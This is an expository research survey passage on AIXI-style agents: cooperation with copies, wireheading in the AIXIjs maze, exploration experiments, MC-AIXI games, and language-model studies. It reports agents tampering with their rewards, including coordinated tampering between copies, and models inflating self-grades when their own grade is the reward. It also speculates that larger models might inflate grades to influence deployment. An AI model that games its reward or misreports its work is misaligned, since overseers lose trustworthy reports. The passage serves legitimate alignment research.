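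*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that a large $\alpha$ is easier to justify for the self-predicting agent, because a universe with two different 100-bit agents takes about 200 bits to describe, while one with two identical agents takes little more than 100. The argument has some force, although a program that copies a move is also very short. The paper also proves that a universal prior always couples the agent's policy to its environment. This coupling is not enough for cooperation, since the agent with $\alpha = 0.04$ also has coupled beliefs and defects forever.

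Cooperation with a copy in a single round is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who changed only its own move would gain. The paper therefore defines an *embedded equilibrium*, in which an agent considering a different move takes into account that similar agents may also change theirs. It proves that self-predicting agents with a grain of truth approach a subjective version, in which every agent's beliefs match what happens. This result is weak in general environments. The paper also proves that any set of deterministic policies forms such an equilibrium under suitable beliefs, since an agent never tests its beliefs about actions it doesn't take.

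### A better model with the same objective

All the cooperation in these examples comes from changed beliefs. The self-predicting agent still maximises the expected discounted sum of its own rewards, which does not include the rival's reward.

In the earlier choice between 0.6 for both agents and 0.7 for itself alone, the agent takes the 0.7. It does this even when certain that the rival is a copy, because the rival's choice does not affect its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defects against a rival that it knows will cooperate whatever happens, and perfect knowledge of the rival makes defecting safer.

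Similarity can also help such agents to tamper with their rewards together. For example, the two players of matching pennies can open the scoring machine only by pressing a switch in the same round. Suppose they have one opportunity to try, with 101 rounds left and a 2% chance that a joint attempt works. A player who presses loses 0.5 on average in that round. A joint attempt gains each player $0.02\cdot 100\cdot 0.5 = 1$ on average, so pressing is worthwhile if the other player is more than 50% likely to press as well. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own, and thinks the other is 30% likely to press, will not press, but an agent that expects the other to press with a probability of 80% if it presses itself will. The players don't need to communicate or care about each other's rewards.

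## What simulations and experiments show

Nobody can run AIXI, but programmers can build a smaller agent with the same structure. They replace the universal mixture with a limited family of hypotheses, and the search through every possible future with a few hundred sampled futures that go only a few steps ahead. A simulation can show how such an agent behaves in a small world and how much its behavior depends on its hypotheses. Such a simulation can't confirm or refute a theorem about AIXI, because the proofs assume the full mixture and the full search.

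### The tile that rewrites rewards

*AIXIjs*, which John Aslanides wrote for his master's thesis, runs several universal agents in small grid mazes in a web browser. In each cycle, the agent moves one tile or stands still, and it sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for walking into a wall. One tile contains a dispenser, which gives the agent 100 points with 75% probability in each cycle it spends there. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can recognise it only by the reward.

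To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. After the agent visits this tile, the reward in every percept is the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. The agent first searched the maze for the dispenser. Its planner looked six steps ahead, and as soon as the tile came within that range, the agent gave up the search and went straight there. After that, every action earned the same reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer any one of them.

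Much of this result was built into the setup. The agent headed for the tile before it had ever been there, so its model must already have predicted what the tile would do. It only had to compare the predicted total reward from tampering with the total from the dispenser. The dispenser can give at most 600 points in six steps, while a single altered reward is more than $10^{13}$ times as large, so even an agent that gave the tile a one-in-a-trillion chance of working would have preferred it. In Ring and Orseau's model, by contrast, the delusion box can only raise the reward to a maximum that the agent might also earn without tampering, so the agent has to be fairly confident that the box exists before it will choose it.

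A tile that set every reward to 100 would have been closer to that model. The agent should still prefer this tile to the dispenser, which gives an average reward of 75, as long as it knows what the tile does. The agent would therefore prefer the tile even without the huge number, but the huge number makes any reward the agent loses by going to the tile irrelevant.

An agent that does not know what the tile does would have to try it to find out, like the agent that held a piece of paper in front of the camera. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) likewise argues that a Bayesian agent would benefit from such an experiment if it were unsure whether tampering would increase its reward. The *AIXIjs* demonstration leaves out this experiment, although Cohen's argument depends on it.

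The demonstration also does not show whether such an agent would defend its altered reward, because nothing in the maze could undo the change. Aslanides presents it as an illustration and writes that wireheading is almost by definition the most rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward. The demonstration does show the effect of a short horizon. However large the reward, the agent ignored the tile until it was six steps away.

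### Exploring for knowledge and exploring for reward

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared a reward-seeking agent with three knowledge-seeking agents. Each agent ran 50 times in the same 10-by-10 maze. The planner sampled 600 futures per decision and looked six steps ahead.

The agents used one of two models of the maze. With the *location model*, the agent knows the layout and has to find out only which of the 100 tiles contains the dispenser. With the *tile model*, it doesn't know the layout either, and it treats each tile as a separate question, so there may be any number of dispensers. The thesis gives the share of reachable tiles that the knowledge-seekers had visited after 200 cycles, with the standard deviation across runs:

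| Agent | What it maximises | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | Change in its beliefs | 77% ± 21 | 99% ± 1 |
| Entropy-seeking ("Square") | $-\xi$, for improbable percepts | 66% ± 27 | 87% ± 8 |
| Entropy-seeking ("Shannon") | $-\log\xi$, for improbable percepts | 66% ± 30 | 73% ± 10 |

With the location model, an information-seeker that has found the dispenser has nothing left to learn, so it wanders at random. The entropy-seekers stay at the dispenser because its irregular payouts are the only percepts they can't predict. With the tile model, an information-seeker that finds one dispenser learns nothing about the other tiles, so it keeps exploring.

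In one run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, the information-seeker found the dispenser early on but kept exploring. By cycle 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. It treated the 100-point reward purely as information about one tile, and the reward had no other influence on where it went.

Part of the difference between the two entropy-seekers probably comes from the planner, which needs the range of possible utilities in advance. The Shannon agent's utility, $-\log\xi$, has no upper limit. According to Aslanides, the agent therefore tends to seek less and less likely percepts.

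The reward-seeker explored more with the tile model than with the location model. When its model allowed for only one dispenser, it stayed there once it had found it. When the model allowed for more, it sometimes left to look for a better one. With either model, it had mostly stopped exploring by about cycle 150. In a larger maze of 20 by 20 tiles, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found the better one. This fits the earlier calculation with two levers, in which AIXI explores only as much as it expects will increase its reward.

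The thesis reports that this agent earned considerably less reward with the tile model than with the location model, while the 2017 paper reports that it did significantly better with the tile model. Because these results contradict each other, the experiments don't settle which model is better for a reward-seeker, but both publications report that the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the model.

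### When the knowledge-seekers earned more reward

Aslanides also compared the rewards of different agents, using the location model. Both entropy-seekers had a higher average reward than the reward-seeker, even though reward plays no part in their goal. The dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward in the maze, so the entropy-seekers collected a lot of reward by watching the noise. This explains why they did well, but not why they did better than the reward-seeker.

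Aslanides had expected the reward-seeker to do at least as well as any other Bayesian agent with the same model and prior. He increased its planning budget to 2,000 sampled futures, well above its rivals' budgets, and got a similar result. He also considered a planner bug that affects only reward-seekers, but found this implausible because the agents differ by just one line of code, and he left the question open.

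AIXI's optimality holds only on average over the environments the agent considers, so this result does not contradict it. Here, those environments include every possible position of the dispenser, but every run used the same position. The guarantee also assumes that the agent plans to the end of its life, whereas here it planned only six steps ahead. Either difference could allow another agent to win, but neither explains why the gap was so large. Moving the dispenser to a random tile before each run would test the effect of the fixed position.

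Two other experiments are relevant to the theory of exploration. In one, Aslanides gave the reward-seeker a dogmatic prior, under which the neighbouring tiles were probably traps where it would lose 5 points per cycle forever. It lost only 1 point per cycle by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there for the whole simulation, although the maze contained no traps.

In the other experiment, an agent used Thompson sampling, which in theory overcomes such priors, but it did poorly even in the ordinary maze. None of its 50 runs found the dispenser within the first 50 cycles. The agent picks a possible position, walks there and waits until its planning period is over, even though four cycles without a payout would have been enough to make it more than 99% sure that the dispenser was elsewhere. Sometimes it picks a position beyond its planning horizon, and then it does nothing useful. The theorems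 about Thompson sampling concern the long run, and 200 cycles in a small maze were apparently not long enough.

### Games against fixed opponents

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI, their approximation of AIXI, in several games with an opponent. It predicts the next percept from its recent history by averaging over many prediction rules, with more weight on simpler ones. In rock-paper-scissors, it could use the last 32 bits of history and plan four steps ahead.

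During the learning phase, MC-AIXI took many actions at random. Veness and colleagues then switched off the random actions and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles:

| Game | Opponent | Experience needed, in cycles | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Plays rock again after winning with rock, otherwise moves at random | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Plays a fixed equilibrium strategy | 5 million | 0.06 |
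| Tic-tac-toe | Moves at random | 500,000 | 0.60 |

These scores are at or near the best possible. In rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. While the opponent moves at random, every choice earns 0 on average, but scissors loses to rock one time in three. The opponent then plays rock again, so paper is certain to win. The best policy is therefore to play scissors until it loses to rock, and then paper. This gives one certain win every four rounds on average, or 0.25 per round.

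A player who moved at random and chose paper only after losing to rock would earn 0.10. To earn 0.25, MC-AIXI must have learned that losing to rock in one round helps it win the next. A simpler planner, which tried each possible move and assumed random moves afterwards, scored 0.20 with the same model. As the theory predicts, the agent used the opponent's win only to predict the opponent's next move.

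Kuhn poker uses three cards, a king, a queen and a jack, and each player can only bet or pass. Against an equilibrium strategy, the second player can win at most an average of 1/18 of a chip per round, or about 0.056, which rounds to the score of 0.06. In tic-tac-toe, a win earns 2 points and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 points per move.

All three opponents are fixed programs that don't learn, read the agent's observations or run the agent's algorithm. Veness and colleagues' convergence result also assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, which would not be true if the opponent learned. The games therefore show that an AIXI-like agent can find and exploit a simple pattern in its opponent's play, but not how two such agents would play against each other.

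In 2006, Poland and Hutter simulated AIXI in repeated games where each player chooses between two moves. Veness and colleagues mention only that AIXI behaved differently in these games from an algorithm that follows expert advice.

The games also provide no evidence about how much reward AIXI would give up for information. MC-AIXI can choose to explore without random actions, but only if the benefit arrives within its short planning horizon. Veness and colleagues added random actions because they could not compute the full Bayesian solution.

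### Why language models are only an analogy

AIXI receives reward as part of its input and chooses each action based on the rewards it predicts. In reinforcement learning for language models, a training program usually samples answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike AIXI, the model need not receive the score as input or predict it.

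A policy trained this way might plan for reward, or it might have learned habits that happened to score well. Either can produce the same behaviour during training. A model that tampers with its score may therefore not be doing so for AIXI's reason, and its behaviour can't confirm or refute a claim about AIXI.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, solve single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

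- In the control condition, the model only did the task, and its reward was an external score.
- In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the "self-grade" condition, its own grade was the reward.

Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average grade the model gave itself minus its average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not, so the models were already overconfident and making the grade the reward added about 0.37. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it was not.

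When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its reward in the self-grade condition contained no information about the quality of the summaries, so training could not improve them. The low accuracy is therefore not good evidence that Llama gave up a task it could have learned. Mistral also inflated its grades, but it still solved about 75% of the arithmetic problems.

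Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best policy if it always earns the maximum reward and honest work always earns less. This is equivalent to the delusion box when the agent is certain the box exists. The proof describes an optimal agent, but the training method doesn't require one. It makes higher grades more likely if higher rewards follow them, whether or not the model represents that connection.

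One could try to distinguish planning from habit by telling the trained model that its grade no longer affects its reward and checking whether it grades more accurately without further training. A model that inflated its grades to get reward would have no reason to continue, while one that did so from habit might. Africa and Ting did not include this test in their three conditions. They caution that larger models might behave differently, and might even inflate grades that have no effect on reward to influence whether people deploy them.

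### Training against a copy

A 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, describes an experiment with the language model Kimi K2.6. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is a copy of the model reading the same text. In one version, two market stallholders each decide whether to hold or slash their price. If both hold, each earns 1, and if both slash, each earns 0. If only one slashes, that one earns 2 and the other loses 1.

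In a sample answer from the first training step, the model chose to hold its price because its copy would reach the same conclusion. The training worked against this reasoning. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each one by what it would earn on average against the others. If 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores about 0.8 and a defecting one about 1.8, so training makes defection more likely. Training continues to favor defection even though a group in which everyone defects earns 0.

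After 70 training steps, the researchers asked the model which decision theory is correct. In 1,000 samples, it named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before training. This theory counts only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting against a copy of oneself. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating with one's copy is irrational, the model said yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training.

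The researchers say this shows that the effect is possible, in a setting they designed to make it easy to observe. They don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training. The result also doesn't show that the model now pursues reward, since its answers to the abstract questions earned no reward.

The scoring rule is the closest link to the theory. It compares what different answers earn against the same group, so it measures the effect of changing one answer while the others stay fixed. The self-predicting agents in the previous section cooperated because they treated their own choice as evidence about their copy's choice, and this scoring rule excludes such evidence.

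*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, proves a related theorem about agents that estimate the value of each action from past rewards. The theorem concerns settings where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. If such an agent explores enough, it can settle only on a policy typical of causal decision theory. The theorem does not strictly cover Kimi, because Kimi's training adjusted its answers directly instead of estimating values.

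A reader's comment on the Redwood Research blog questions how deep this connection is. Training picks actions at random from a given policy, so they are usually not correlated with anything else in the environment except through their causal effects. The commenter suggests a prisoner's dilemma between copies that use the same random draws and so always make the same choice. Cooperating would then earn 1 and defecting 0, and the same kind of training would make cooperation more likely.
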